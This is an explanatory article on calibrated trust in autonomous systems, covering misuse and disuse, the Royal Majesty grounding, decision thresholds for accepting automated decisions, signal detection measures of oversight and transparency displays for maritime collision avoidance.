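# Calibrating trust in autonomous systems: transparency about intent, collision risk and the acceptance of automated decisions

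## What calibrated trust is and why a machine's intent matters

Calibrated trust in a machine matches what the machine can do in the situation at hand. The idea comes from human factors, the study of how people work with equipment. It applies wherever a system acts with some independence while a person decides whether to leave it alone, overrule it or get out of its way. Examples include ships' autopilots, aircraft, partly automated cars, robots and software that gives advice.

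A pedestrian is at a crossing, and a car with nobody at the wheel is 40 metres away, approaching at 30 kilometres an hour. At a steady speed it will reach her in just under five seconds. If its software plans to yield and it brakes gently, say at 2 metres per second squared, it needs only about 17 metres to stop. So for the first 23 metres, or nearly three seconds, the car moves the same way whether or not it is going to stop. During that time she has to predict whether it will yield, and she can't judge from its motion or make eye contact with a driver.

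In everyday speech, whether a pedestrian "trusts" a driverless car can refer to four different things. *Trust* is her attitude, meaning how far she expects the car to help her achieve her goal of reaching the far kerb when she can't be certain of it and could get hurt. *Reliance* is behaviour, such as stepping off the kerb because she counts on the car to brake. *Compliance* is following a particular recommendation or warning, such as walking when the car lights up a sign telling her to. *Acceptance* is her willingness to have such cars on her street and to let their decisions stand, whether or not the decisions are right. She may distrust the car and step out anyway because she is late, or be happy to have driverless cars in town but never walk in front of a moving one.

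### Trust as an attitude that should fit the machine

Much of this vocabulary goes back to Lee and See's 2004 review, *Trust in automation*. Researchers had variously defined trust as an expectation, a willingness to be vulnerable, or the state of being vulnerable. Lee and See organised these definitions using a chain from the psychologists Ajzen and Fishbein, in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour as far as circumstances allow. In this chain, trust is an attitude and reliance is a behaviour.

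People's trust in automation does not always match their use of it. An operator may trust an automatic controller and intend to use it, yet leave it off because there is no time to engage it or because the benefit does not justify the effort. Workload and self-confidence can also change behaviour without changing trust. Reported trust and observed behaviour are therefore weak evidence of each other. Lee and See describe a study by Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman (1993), which measured people's general tendency towards complacency about automation and then had them monitor a system of constant reliability. The high scorers caught 53.4% of its failures and the low scorers 18.7%, the reverse of what one would expect. Lee and See suggest, as a possibility worth investigating, that people inclined to trust may be better at adjusting their trust to the system they are using.

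They define *calibration* as the correspondence between a person's trust and the system's capabilities, an idea they trace to Muir's 1987 work, among others. On a graph with capability on the horizontal axis and trust on the vertical, the diagonal represents good calibration. Points above the line represent overtrust, where trust exceeds what the system can do, and points below it represent distrust.

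Lee and See add two further properties, resolution and specificity, because trust can be right on average and still be wrong in particular situations. Suppose a driving system handles 99 of every 100 motorway merges without help but only 80 of every 100 town junctions, and its owner thinks it succeeds about nine times in ten everywhere. Her estimate is about right on average, but too low for merges and too high for junctions. Her trust has poor *resolution*, meaning that a large difference in capability produces little or no difference in trust. *Specificity* concerns what the trust attaches to. With high functional specificity, she would trust the merging function and the junction function separately instead of trusting "the car". With high temporal specificity, her trust would also change from moment to moment, falling when heavy rain starts to degrade the sensors and recovering afterwards.

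More trust is not good in itself. *How Much Trust is Enough?* (Beltrão, de Souza and colleagues, 2026) summarises Muir's early proposals, which were to help users perceive how trustworthy a machine is, give them explicit criteria for judging it, support them in deciding which functions to hand over, and correct whichever part of their trust had gone wrong. The paper applies this idea to questionnaires. Beltrão and colleagues surveyed 711 people about police facial recognition and 227 about paying by face, and they argue that a healthy answer lies in the moderate-to-high range and that "I trust it completely" may be a sign of overtrust. This range is a sensible prompt for further questions, but it can't establish calibration, because the respondents had only watched short videos and a score can be judged too high or too low only by comparing it with what the system does.

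What people base their trust on matters as well as how much of it they have. Lee and See distinguish three grounds:

- *Performance* is what the system does, its record of reliability and competence. The pedestrian has seen these cars stop many times.
- *Process* is how the system works, and whether its methods suit the situation. She knows that the car scans for people and brakes for anyone on the crossing.
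- *Purpose* is why its designers built it, and whether people are using it as they intended. She knows that the makers designed it for city streets with crossings like this one.

People also infer one ground for trust from another, for instance concluding from a system's good record that its method must be sound. Lee and See argue that trust based on several grounds tends to be more robust than trust based on only one. Someone who knows only that a system has performed well for a long time has little basis for predicting how it will perform when conditions change.

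### Misuse, disuse and the Royal Majesty

In 1997 Parasuraman and Riley distinguished the use of automation from three ways it goes wrong. *Use* is voluntarily switching automation on or off. *Misuse* is overreliance, which leads to monitoring failures or biased decisions. *Disuse* is neglect of automation that would have helped. It often happens because designers set an alarm's threshold without considering how rare the danger is, and operators begin to ignore the alarm after too many false alerts. Lee and See give the example of paper mills, where some operators rejected automatic controllers and lost much of the benefit. *Abuse* is when designers and managers automate functions without regard for the effect on human performance, leaving the operator with whatever tasks remain.

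For systems that give advice, *Adaptable Automation Transparency* uses the same terms for single decisions, calling it misuse to accept incorrect advice and disuse to reject correct advice. Whether the person's choice was reasonable at the time is a separate question, which depends on how likely the advice was to be correct and how serious a mistake would have been.

The standard example of misuse is the grounding of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*. On 10 June 1995, on its way from Bermuda to Boston with 1,509 people aboard, the ship ran onto a shoal about 10 miles east of Nantucket Island, about 17 miles from where its officers thought it was. Nobody was hurt, and the damage and lost revenue came to about $7 million. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigated the accident, and its report, *Grounding of the Panamanian Passenger Ship Royal Majesty* (1997), is still instructive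 because it shows how ordinary each step leading to the grounding was.

About 52 minutes after departure, the cable to the GPS antenna came loose. Without satellite signals, the receiver switched to dead reckoning, which estimates position from the ship's speed and heading without correcting for wind or current. The receiver signaled the change with a series of chirps lasting one second in total, and from then on it showed the abbreviations SOL and DR on a display about three inches high. It also marked its data as invalid, but the autopilot was not programmed to check for that mark, and nobody had connected an external alarm to the receiver's alarm switch. The autopilot kept steering by the estimated position while wind and sea pushed the ship to the west-southwest.

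The officers relied on an alarm to warn them of bad position data. It compared the GPS position with the autopilot's dead reckoning and was set to sound if the two differed by more than 200 metres. Once the GPS was also dead reckoning from the same speed and compass inputs, the two positions were almost identical and the alarm could not sound. The officers plotted the ship's position on a chart every hour, as the master required, but they took the coordinates from the GPS. A separate radio navigation receiver on the bridge, the Loran-C, gave the correct position at the site of the grounding.

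The crew then misread or ignored evidence from outside the ship. The chief officer saw a buoy on radar about where he expected one, took it for the entrance to the Boston traffic lanes and did not confirm it by eye. The second officer never saw the next buoy but told the master that he had, because the GPS showed the ship on track. Lookouts reported red lights where there should have been none, and later blue and white water ahead, but the second officer did not act on either report. According to the NTSB, the crew missed the error for more than 34 hours.

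The NTSB put the officers' "overreliance on the automated features" first in its statement of probable cause. It also named the cruise line's failure to train them, deficiencies in the design of the bridge system and its procedures, and the second officer's failure to act on the cues he had. In Parasuraman and Riley's terms, the case is mainly one of misuse, with a good deal of abuse. In Lee and See's terms, the problem was less too much trust overall than poor temporal specificity. The GPS had earned a high level of trust by working well for three and a half years, but the officers' trust did not change when the receiver lost its signal on this voyage.

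### What automation leaves for people to do

Telling officers like these to pay more attention tends to fail, for reasons Bainbridge (1983) had explained twelve years earlier in *Ironies of Automation*. The paper is mainly about process plants, with some examples from flight decks. A designer who thinks people are unreliable automates whatever can be automated and leaves the operator the remaining tasks of watching the system and taking over when it fails.

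People are bad at monitoring automation. Bainbridge cites vigilance studies which found that even a highly motivated person cannot maintain effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a source of information where very little happens. The classic remedy is to make operators keep a log, but she observes that people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. The hourly plots on the *Royal Majesty* fit that description well.

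Taking over is harder still. Manual skill fades without practice, so a formerly expert operator who has spent months monitoring may handle the controls like a novice. Operators also need a running picture of what the process is doing, which takes time to build. In manually controlled plants, they might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get the feel of the process. An operator who has to step in without warning has no such picture. Operators also usually have to step in when something is already wrong and the task demands more skill than average. Bainbridge concludes that the most successful automation, which rarely needs a person, may require the greatest investment in training.

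Bainbridge also pointed out that if a computer makes decisions faster and on more dimensions than a person can, the person cannot check them in real time and can only judge whether they seem "acceptable". But if the computer is there because human judgement was not good enough, it is unclear what standard of acceptability the person should apply. She called this an impossible task. As a partial answer, she proposed that where an operator must check the details, the computer should decide by methods and at a pace the operator can follow, even if this is less efficient.

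### Why prediction depends on intent

To judge what a machine will do next, a person needs to know more than its present state. In the 1990s, the human factors researcher Mica Endsley set out the most widely used account of *situation awareness*, which has three levels: perceiving the relevant things nearby, comprehending what they mean together, and projecting what will happen next. The pedestrian sees the car, its distance and its speed, understands that they are on course to collide, and has to project whether the car will slow down.

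A person can project where a drifting buoy will go from its position, its motion and some knowledge of currents. A machine that selects its own actions can do several things from the same position at the same speed, so to project its behaviour a person needs to know its *intent*, meaning the action it plans to take next and the goal that action serves (the word doesn't imply a mind). Otherwise she must infer the plan from early signs in its movement, and there are none in the first three seconds at the crossing.

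Making intent visible is one part of *transparency*, a word with two nearly opposite meanings in this field. *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance*, a systematic literature review, calls them "seeing-through" and "seeing-into". A remote-controlled robot is transparent in the seeing-through sense when the operator can forget it is there and work as if by hand. Only seeing-into transparency helps with calibrating trust. It makes the machine conspicuous, with a display that shows what the machine is doing, why, and what it will do next.

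Intent, meaning what a system is about to do, is easy to confuse with other things that a transparent system might reveal. Reasons explain why the system chose an action. Confidence is how sure it is of what it perceives or of how the action will turn out. Stated limits are the conditions outside which nobody should rely on it. Research definitions separate these categories in slightly different ways. *Adaptive trust calibration for human-AI collaboration* quotes a definition that lists intent, performance, future plans and reasoning separately, while formal models of what to disclose sort the same material into levels. Lee and See's "purpose" is what the designers built the system for, not what the system is about to do.

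The *Royal Majesty* case shows why the distinctions between intent, confidence and limits matter. The officers could always see the autopilot's intent as a planned track on a clear, convincing radar map. Two abbreviations on a small screen indicated its confidence. The NTSB thought the officers probably did not know one of the system's limits, that their position alarm could not detect this kind of failure. The vivid display of the plan probably made matters worse because it seemed to prove that the ship was on the planned track.

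Experiments on advice systems point to a similar but milder problem. According to *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability*, greater transparency typically helps people accept correct advice and reject incorrect advice, but some studies found no benefit, and others found that people used automation less accurately because they became biased towards agreeing with it. Some evidence suggests that the source of trust also matters. *Using fNIRS to Identify Transparency- and Reliability-Sensitive Markers of Trust* describes an experiment by Hussein and colleagues with a simulated swarm of drones, in which trust built mainly on reliability made people rely on the swarm more, whereas trust built on transparency led to more correct rejections, which is the more valuable result for calibration.

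How much of this a person can use depends on their role. Supervisors, such as a ship's officer or an operator watching several vehicles from a control room, usually have training and displays and can veto or replace a plan, but they may be far from the scene and responsible for many things at once. Drivers and passengers are inside the machine and share its risks. A driver may have to take over at short notice, with the faded skills and poor grasp of the situation that Bainbridge described, while a passenger may be able to do little beyond deciding whether to ride again. People outside, such as pedestrians, cyclists and the crews of other vessels, often never chose to deal with the system. They have no manual for it and sometimes only a few seconds to work out what it will do.

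## Working out when relying on the system is right

A supervisor has the clearest choice of anyone who deals with an autonomous system, because she can accept its decision or replace it with her own. Suppose she oversees, from a control room on shore, a ship that steers itself around other vessels. The system decides to hold its course past a tanker. She wants the ship to pass safely and doesn't mind whether it follows the system's plan or hers.

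If a mistake does the same harm whoever makes it, the operator should accept the system's decision when the system is more likely to be right than she is. Both chances depend on what she can see at that moment. A system that is right in 90% of encounters overall may be right in only 60% of those where its display shows the radar contact dropping out. Her own chance of being right may also fall in those encounters, because she is looking at the same poor radar picture.

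Relying on the AI whenever it is more likely than the person to be right still means accepting some wrong decisions. *Who Should I Trust* (2023) compared three ways of using estimates of which of the two was more likely to be right. When the AI was more likely to be right but was wrong, the performance of the person and AI together did not differ significantly between the three methods.

### How costs move the threshold

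Mistakes rarely cost the same. Call the system's chance of being right *p* and the supervisor's *h*. Accepting goes wrong with probability 1 − *p*, and overriding goes wrong with probability 1 − *h*. She should accept when (1 − *p*) times the cost of a mistake she accepts is smaller than (1 − *h*) times the cost of a mistake she makes by overriding. Rearranged, the condition is:

*p* > 1 − (1 − *h*) × (cost of a mistaken override ÷ cost of a mistaken acceptance)

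Suppose an operator is right 80% of the time. If mistakenly accepting the system's decision and mistakenly overriding it are equally harmful, accepting is better when the system is more than 80% likely to be right. When wrongly holding course risks a collision, while the operator's own mistakes mostly lead to a long detour, a mistaken acceptance might be four times as harmful as a mistaken override. The threshold then rises to 95%. For an emergency stop, the mistaken override is more harmful, because wrongly accepting the stop wastes some time and wrongly cancelling it could kill someone. Even if the override is only twice as harmful, the threshold falls to 60%.

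Overriding the system also takes effort. In *Is the Most Accurate AI the Best Teammate?*, Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2020) included this effort in a model where a correct result earns 1 point, a mistake loses β points and working the problem out oneself loses λ points. A rational person with accuracy *a* accepts the system's answer when its confidence is at least *a* − λ/(1 + β). With *a* at 80%, λ at 0.2 and β at 1, the threshold is 70%. Raising β to 9 brings it to 78%, so saving effort justifies very little extra reliance when mistakes carry a large penalty. The model assumes that the person is equally accurate on every case and that the system's stated confidence is correct, but real supervisors can't count on either.

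### Two acceptance rates and 1,000 encounters

To judge how well a supervisor is doing, we need to know both how often she accepts the system's right decisions and how often she rejects its wrong ones. A single acceptance rate doesn't separate the two.

Suppose the ship has 1,000 encounters and the system makes the right decision in 900 of them. Suppose also that when the supervisor overrides the system, she errs 20% of the time, whether or not the system was right. Overriding a right decision is therefore often harmless, because there is usually more than one safe way past another vessel.

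At first she accepts 90% of the right decisions and 80% of the wrong ones. She overrides 90 right decisions, and 18 of those overrides end badly. She accepts 80 wrong decisions, all of which end badly, and overrides the other 20, 4 of which end badly. The total is 102 bad outcomes.

The company then installs a persuasive new display, and she accepts 98% of right decisions and 98% of wrong ones. On average, overriding 18 right decisions now causes 3.6 bad outcomes, accepting 98 wrong ones causes 98, and overriding the other 2 wrong ones causes 0.4. The total is again 102. Each extra percentage point of right decisions accepted prevents 1.8 bad outcomes, and each extra point of wrong decisions accepted adds 0.8. The display raised acceptance of right decisions by 8 points, which prevented 14.4 bad outcomes, but it also raised acceptance of wrong decisions by 18 points, which added 14.4.

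With a different display, she accepts 98% of the system's right decisions but only 40% of its wrong ones. This leads to about 56 bad outcomes, of which 3.6 come from overriding right decisions, 40 from accepting wrong ones and 12 from replacing wrong ones with bad decisions of her own.

Her overall acceptance was 89% at the start, 98% with the persuasive display and 92% with the useful one. The first two cases each had 102 bad outcomes, so higher acceptance alone is not evidence of safety. Without her, the system's own mistakes would have caused 100 bad outcomes.

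### Telling right from wrong, or just accepting more

Signal detection theory, a mathematical account of how people pick out signals from noise, separates two things that could change a supervisor's acceptance rates: how well she can tell right decisions from wrong ones, and how sound a decision must look before she accepts it. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) applies the theory to people who look for inaccurate or unfair outputs. Right decisions tend to look sounder to the supervisor than wrong ones, but the two groups overlap, so she sets a cut-off and accepts whatever looks sounder than that.

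*Sensitivity*, written d′, is the distance between the two groups, or how well she can tell right from wrong. *Bias*, written c, describes where she puts the cut-off. If H is the share of right decisions she accepts and F the share of wrong decisions she accepts, then d′ = z(H) − z(F) and c = −½[z(H) + z(F)], where z converts a proportion into standard deviations on a normal curve. A d′ of zero means she can't tell right from wrong at all, and a negative c means she leans towards accepting. (Researchers call H the hit rate and F the false alarm rate, which is confusing in a field full of real alarms.)

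| | Right decisions accepted | Wrong decisions rejected | d′ | c | Bad outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 90% | 20% | 0.44 | −1.06 | 102 |
| Persuasive display | 98% | 2% | 0 | −2.05 | 102 |
| Useful display | 98% | 60% | 2.31 | −0.90 | 56 |

The persuasive display removed what little ability she had to spot errors. The total stayed the same only because the system was better than she was, so accepting more of its decisions, right and wrong, made up for the loss.

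In *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (2024), 131 students each chose uninhabited vehicles for 200 missions, with automated advice that was right 75% of the time. When the display also showed how the system had reached its recommendation, the students accepted more right advice but rejected wrong advice no more often. Their d′, a measure of how well they told right advice from wrong, rose, and they also became more inclined to agree with the advice.

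*Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) points out that a design may change how much evidence people demand without changing their overall score, so accuracy and agreement rates can miss the shift. It also found that expertise in the subject did not protect people from this.

People can also be biased towards rejecting a system's answers. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, reanalysed more than 41,000 judgements from ten datasets, including skin cancer diagnosis and the detection of faked videos. When people's own judgements differed from the AI's, they adopted its answer in 34% of cases where it was right and rejected it in 80% of cases where it was wrong. Those rates give a d′ of about 0.43, which again indicates poor sensitivity, and a c of about +0.63, which indicates a tendency to accept too little. They aren't directly comparable with the rates in the ship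 example, which count every decision and not only disagreements.

Counting errors by type can lead to the wrong remedy. In the supervisor's first 1,000 encounters, 80 of the 102 bad outcomes came from accepting wrong decisions, which looks like overreliance, yet she would have done slightly better by accepting everything. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) identifies this contradiction in published experiments and traces it to the usual definition of appropriate reliance, which is to accept the AI when it is right and reject it when it is wrong. The paper instead compares how often a person follows the AI when the two disagree with how often a perfectly rational person with the same information would. It then distinguishes the loss caused by following the AI too often or too seldom from the loss caused by following it on the wrong occasions.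 The supervisor would avoid 2 bad outcomes by accepting everything and 82 by telling right decisions from wrong ones perfectly.

### When the person and the system make the same mistakes

The example assumes that the supervisor's errors are independent of the system's, so she errs on 20% of encounters whether the system is right or wrong. But fog, an unusual vessel or a misleading radar echo could easily cause both to err on the same encounter.

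Suppose she still errs on 200 of the 1,000 encounters when working alone, but 60 of those errors fall among the 100 encounters that the system also gets wrong. The useful display now gives about 79 bad outcomes instead of 56, because she overrides 60 of the system's wrong decisions but 36 of those encounters still end badly. The starting position gives 106 and the persuasive display still gives 102. If she errs on every encounter the system gets wrong, the useful display also gives 102. Spotting the system's errors no longer helps, because she has no better plan.

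Recent measurements suggest that the assumption often fails. Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, collected judgements from 416 people on 3,957 items, such as whether an AI agent's plan was unsafe. Groups of three, deciding by vote, were right on 62.5% of all items but on only 36.7% of those that the AI model Sonnet got wrong. When people chose from three candidate answers that Sonnet had written, accuracy on those items fell to 20.6%, while overall accuracy barely changed. The researchers picked tasks that models find hard and did not design the comparison to prove cause, so the figures don't carry over to ships, but they suggest that seeing a system's answer first can lead people to make the same mistakes as the system. People were still a better check on Sonnet than another AI model was, because that model's errors overlapped more with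 Sonnet's.

Byun and Wilder (2026), in *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*, also found positively correlated errors when they compared human predictions with those of language models. Asking the models to focus on factors others might have missed reduced the correlation but did not consistently remove it. They argue mathematically that someone who doesn't know exactly how good a system is can still combine its judgement with hers in a way that is guaranteed to help, if their errors tend to go in opposite directions and the system is at least somewhat informative. If the errors tend to go in the same direction, she gets that guarantee only when the system is good enough, and her own judgement poor enough, to outweigh the correlation.

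One way around the problem is to ask a second person to judge the case unaided whenever the first disagrees with the AI. Berger and colleagues calculated that this would have beaten giving people advice in all ten datasets, by about 4.5 percentage points overall. The second person sided with the AI in 71% of the disagreements where it was right, but rejected its answer in only 47% of those where it was wrong, as would be expected if some cases are hard for everyone. The method also requires a second person and time to consult them, and a supervisor may have neither when a tanker is approaching.

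### Why reliable systems fail unnoticed

Making the system more reliable reduces the number of bad outcomes but makes the remaining failures harder to catch. Endsley (2017), in *From Here to Autonomy*, calls this the *automation conundrum*: as a system gains autonomy and becomes more reliable and robust, its operators become less aware of the situation and less likely to be able to take over when needed.

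As a system becomes more reliable, a smaller share of its supervisor's doubts are justified. Suppose a useful display makes her doubt 60% of wrong decisions and 2% of right ones. If the system is wrong in 100 of 1,000 encounters, she has 78 doubts, and 60 of them are justified. If engineers improve the system until it is wrong only once in 1,000 encounters, she has about 21 doubts per 1,000, and fewer than one in 30 is justified. Even when she doubts a decision, the system is then about 97% likely to be right, while her own judgment is 80% likely to be right. If mistaken acceptances and mistaken overrides do equal harm, she should accept the decision, although this means she will sensibly accept the rare wrong one too. If a mistaken acceptance does ten times as much harm as a mistaken override, she should accept only when the system is at least 98% likely to be right, so she should act on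 her doubts even though nearly all of them will be false.

People also change how they work. Bainbridge described the limits of attention, and *On the road to autonomy, remember the operator* (2016) adds complacency and excessive trust, which both get worse as the automation gets better. An earlier experiment by Gegoff and colleagues, described in *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use*, found that people rejected wrong advice less often when the adviser was highly reliable. Showing them the adviser's reasoning did not fix this, possibly because they didn't look at it closely enough.

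Giving a system more of the work can reduce people's situation awareness, even if the system's reliability stays the same. Slides from the National Academies on a 2013 meta-analysis by Onnasch, Wickens and colleagues report this loss while the automation is working well.

A supervisor can't be expected to catch most of the failures of a very reliable system, so a safety case that depends on her doing so is weak. The more reliable system is still preferable, because one uncaught failure in 1,000 encounters is far better than 56 bad outcomes.

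### Workload, risk and skill

The threshold in Bansal and colleagues' model helps explain Lee and See's point that reliance can change while trust stays the same. If two other ships need the supervisor's attention, working out her own plan is a greater burden, so λ rises and the threshold falls. When the stakes rise, the threshold rises towards her own accuracy. A more skilled supervisor should demand more of the system before accepting its decisions, because her own plans are more likely to be right.

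Skill affects how people respond to a system's advice as well as the threshold for relying on it. *Advancing Human-AI Complementarity* (2022) tested people with an assistant that was right 75% of the time and found that their unaided performance significantly affected how often they agreed with it, both when it was right and when it was wrong. To apply the threshold, people also need a fair idea of their own accuracy, but a supervisor who rarely steers gets little evidence of how accurate she is.

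Decision aids can also add to the workload. The U.S. Air Force, drawing on some four decades of research, warns that they can make people take longer to decide, often without the hoped-for gain in accuracy. If a supervisor accepts more of the system's decisions after getting a new display, she may have learned to judge the system better, or she may just have less time to check it.

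## Choosing what the system should reveal

What a new display shows partly determines whether it helps a supervisor judge a system or just makes her agree with it. Researchers have proposed several schemes for classifying the information a system could reveal, and one encounter at sea is enough to compare them.

The supervisor's ship is heading north at 12 knots. A ferry four nautical miles north and four east of it is heading west at the same speed, so the two will reach the same point in 20 minutes. Under the collision regulations, when two motor vessels are crossing, the one with the other on its starboard (right) side must give way and should avoid passing in front. The ship's collision avoidance system therefore plans to turn 20 degrees to starboard and pass behind the ferry. If the ship turns now and the ferry keeps its course and speed, they will pass about one nautical mile apart.

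### Goals, reasons and outcomes

In 2014, Chen and colleagues at the U.S. Army Research Laboratory published the *situation awareness-based agent transparency* model, or SAT. In *The Operationalisation of Agent Transparency and Evidence for Its Impact*, Bhaskara (2017) traces the model to Endsley's levels of situation awareness, Lee and See's grounds for trust, and a framework that describes software agents by their beliefs, desires and intentions. SAT has three levels, and experimenters usually add each level to the ones below it.

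Level 1 is the system's current state, its goal and the action it proposes. Here that means the ship's position and speed, the planned turn and a label showing that the ship will give way. Without these, the supervisor sees a ship heading steadily for a collision and may take over unnecessarily.

Level 2 is the system's reasoning. The display would mark the ferry as a crossing vessel with right of way and show what limits the manoeuvre, such as a fishing boat to port. A supervisor who would have preferred a turn to port can then see why the system rejected it. If the system had wrongly classified the ferry as the give-way vessel, she could catch the error before accepting a plan to hold course.

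Level 3 is the projected outcome and how uncertain it is. The display would show the expected gap of one nautical mile and how much it depends on the ferry. If the ferry slows to 8 knots just as the ship turns, the gap shrinks to about 0.2 nautical miles. A supervisor might accept the turn after seeing only the planned track, but with this range they can ask for a wider turn while there is still time.

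Researchers don't always put the same information at the same level. *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* places the system's intent at level 1, but *Advancing Human-Machine Teaming* (2025), a survey, summarises the model's three parts as status, reasoning and future plans. A specification that requires "level 1 transparency" could therefore include the planned turn or leave it out, so listing the items themselves is safer.

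### What the system is for and who does what

Lyons's 2013 scheme for robots goes beyond the encounter itself. As Bhaskara describes it, four of its parts cover what a person should understand about the machine:

- The *intentional model*, despite its name, covers what Lee and See call purpose. If the supervisor knows that the designers built the system to handle one conflict at a time, she won't leave it in charge when a second vessel joins the first.
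- The *task model* covers its current goal, its progress, its abilities and the errors it tends to make. Seeing that the turn is only half complete could stop her from cancelling it because the gap still looks small.
- The *analytical model* is how it reaches decisions. If she knows that it estimates the ferry's speed partly from the ferry's own radio broadcasts, she has a reason to check that speed when the broadcasts stop.
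- The *environmental model* is what it senses of its surroundings. A notice that fog has blinded the cameras could keep her from accepting a doubtful identification of the other vessel.

The other two parts concern the person. The *teamwork model* shows who is responsible for each task and how much autonomy the system currently has. Without it, the supervisor might wait for the ship to turn while the system waits for her approval, and neither a planned track nor a good explanation would reveal the misunderstanding. The *human state model* covers the system's estimate of whether the person is tired, distressed or overloaded. In the ferry case, it could stop the system from handing control to someone unfit to take it.

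Much of this belongs in training, because the system's purpose stays the same from one encounter to the next. The screen is for information that changes, such as who has control.

### Working back from the decision

In 2000, Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens divided information processing into stages so that designers could decide which parts of a task to automate. Van de Merwe (2023), in *Teaming with automation in future maritime systems*, uses the same stages (detecting conditions, analysing them, planning an action and carrying it out) to decide what a ship should disclose.

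Van de Merwe, Mallam and colleagues (2023), in *Operationalising Automation Transparency for Maritime Collision Avoidance*, turned these stages into layers on a radar screen. They reasoned that a supervisor first wants to know whether the system can avoid the collision, so they started with its decision and worked back towards the sensors. Showing everything at once would probably overload the supervisor, while a few isolated items would not explain the system's behaviour.

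Their illustrations show a head-on encounter. Applied to the ferry, the layers would look like this, with a row added for the action stage:

| Stage | What the screen shows | Mistake it could prevent |
|---|---|---|
| Planning | Track for the next 18 minutes, "GW" for give way, next course and speed | Assuming the ship will turn when it plans to hold course |
| Analysis | Ferry in red as the main risk, other relevant vessels in orange, type of conflict, room to manoeuvre | Ordering a turn towards another vessel |
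| Detection | Every detected object with its type, state of each sensor | Accepting a plan that ignores a boat the sensors have missed |
| Action | Actual course and speed beside the planned ones | Assuming the turn has begun when the steering has failed |

The detection layer can't display an object that no sensor has picked up. It can help the supervisor notice such an object only if they compare the display with another source, such as a camera picture or a report from another ship.

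The layers came from an analysis of what navigators need to know. Two licensed navigators then talked through five situations, including a crossing, and said how they thought the system would resolve each one. Two people are enough to find confusing symbols but too few to show that the layers help supervisors make better decisions. The thesis *Agent Transparency and Human Performance in Supervisory Control* also reports an experiment with 34 navigators, which found that transparency affected situation awareness and task performance but found no effect on workload.

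### When showing more has helped

Van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir had already reviewed the wider evidence in *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance* (2022). Their search returned 1,714 records, from which they kept 17 experimental studies. Eight of these used SAT, one used Lyons's scheme and the other eight drew on various sources. Every study compared more transparency with less, and the results depended largely on what people had to do.

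In six studies, people responded to the system's proposals, as a supervisor does when approving a turn. Three of these found that people accepted more correct proposals and rejected more incorrect ones, while another found no effect on accuracy. None found a change in workload. Two studies found faster response times, one found slower ones and one found no difference.

The five studies in which people supervised a system and could step in also leaned towards a benefit, with better or unchanged situation awareness and mostly lower workload. One exception involved a simple robot on a track. The robot already reported what it had perceived and what it was doing, for example that it was turning right because of an obstacle. Adding that the turn was "in order to avoid a collision" did not improve people's situation awareness, but their reported workload rose, apparently because they had more to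 read.

One exception comes from *Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle* (2019), in which Skraaning and Jamieson tested licensed operators in a nuclear power plant simulator. In the first two experiments, displays showed what automation was doing to individual pieces of equipment, and operators responded faster, noticed more problems and reported less workload. In the third, automation ran a start-up across the whole plant, and separate screens showed its activities. Those screens improved neither situation awareness nor workload, and operators noticed fewer process deviations and made fewer checks. The 2022 review suggests that operators couldn't watch the plant and the automation at once, and that the extra screens drew their attention. But the third experiment changed both the kind of automation and the way it was displayed, so it can't show which change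 explains the different results.

The remaining six studies showed no clear pattern. Their participants only monitored the system, so there was little performance to measure.

The evidence for the review's hopeful conclusion is fairly weak. Twelve of the 17 studies used students or other people without expertise in the task, and the samples ranged from 10 to 176 people. The results could also depend on how researchers measured situation awareness. In one study, transparency improved scores when people answered questions about the situation, but not when they rated their own awareness.

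### Doubts about the models and the average benefit

Evidence supporting a display does not necessarily validate the transparency model behind it. Rajabiyazdi and Jamieson's 2020 review of four transparency models found that attempts to validate them were largely incomplete or inconclusive. Researchers had interpreted SAT's levels differently, and similar experiments had produced inconsistent results.

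Bhaskara compared five earlier studies and found that showing an agent's reasoning generally improved performance, but adding more information sometimes made it worse. Showing uncertainty had mixed effects. In one study, reasoning and predicted outcomes improved situation awareness, but the benefit disappeared when the display also showed uncertainty. In another, uncertainty information was the only addition that increased trust. Uncertainty information also made a display seem more usable in one experiment and less usable in another.

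Meta-analyses, which combine results statistically, also disagree. In 2023, Sargent, Walter and Wickens pooled 81 studies and found that transparency had a large benefit for accuracy, had a medium benefit for speed, and made people depend more on automation, according to *Transparent systems, opaque results* (Pharmer, Wickens and Clegg, 2025). In *How Machine Learning Transparency Affects Decision Making* (2023), Rajabiyazdi instead grouped experiments by how many kinds of information they added. For one group of ten comparable studies, Rajabiyazdi could not conclude in *Meta-analysis of Automation Transparency* that transparency improved task performance on average.

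The two results don't directly contradict each other. Ten varied studies can easily miss a real benefit, and Rajabiyazdi had not yet assessed the quality of the studies or the risk that unfavourable results went unpublished. A large average across 81 studies may combine very useful displays with useless ones. A shipbuilder can't tell from either figure whether a particular display will help with the ferry.

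### Showing the path or the reasons

The system should show its planned path first, because a supervisor can read it at a glance and compare it with what she would do herself. If she has no plan of her own, she has little to compare it with, so she also needs the system's reasons.

Reasons seem to prevent needless rejections better than they expose errors. In *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use*, among students who saw no confidence labels, acceptance of correct advice rose from 85% to 91% when the system gave reasons, but rejection of wrong advice rose only from 72% to 73%. For the ferry, this suggests an explanation would do more to stop the supervisor from cancelling a good turn than to help her spot a bad one.

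Designers can also explain some of the system's reasons in advance. Pharmer and colleagues had 72 students steer a simulated ship with an aid that gave the right advice on 28 of 32 turns. The researchers told the students beforehand that the aid took the collision regulations into account. When the aid correctly advised a left turn, contrary to the simplified rule the students had learned, the students followed it 61% of the time, compared with 48% in an earlier study. They followed wrong advice 68% of the time, compared with 85% in the earlier study. The comparison is suggestive at best, because different students took part and the researchers had also changed the aid so that it did weigh the regulations. Still, an explanation given in advance takes up no screen space and no time during an encounter.

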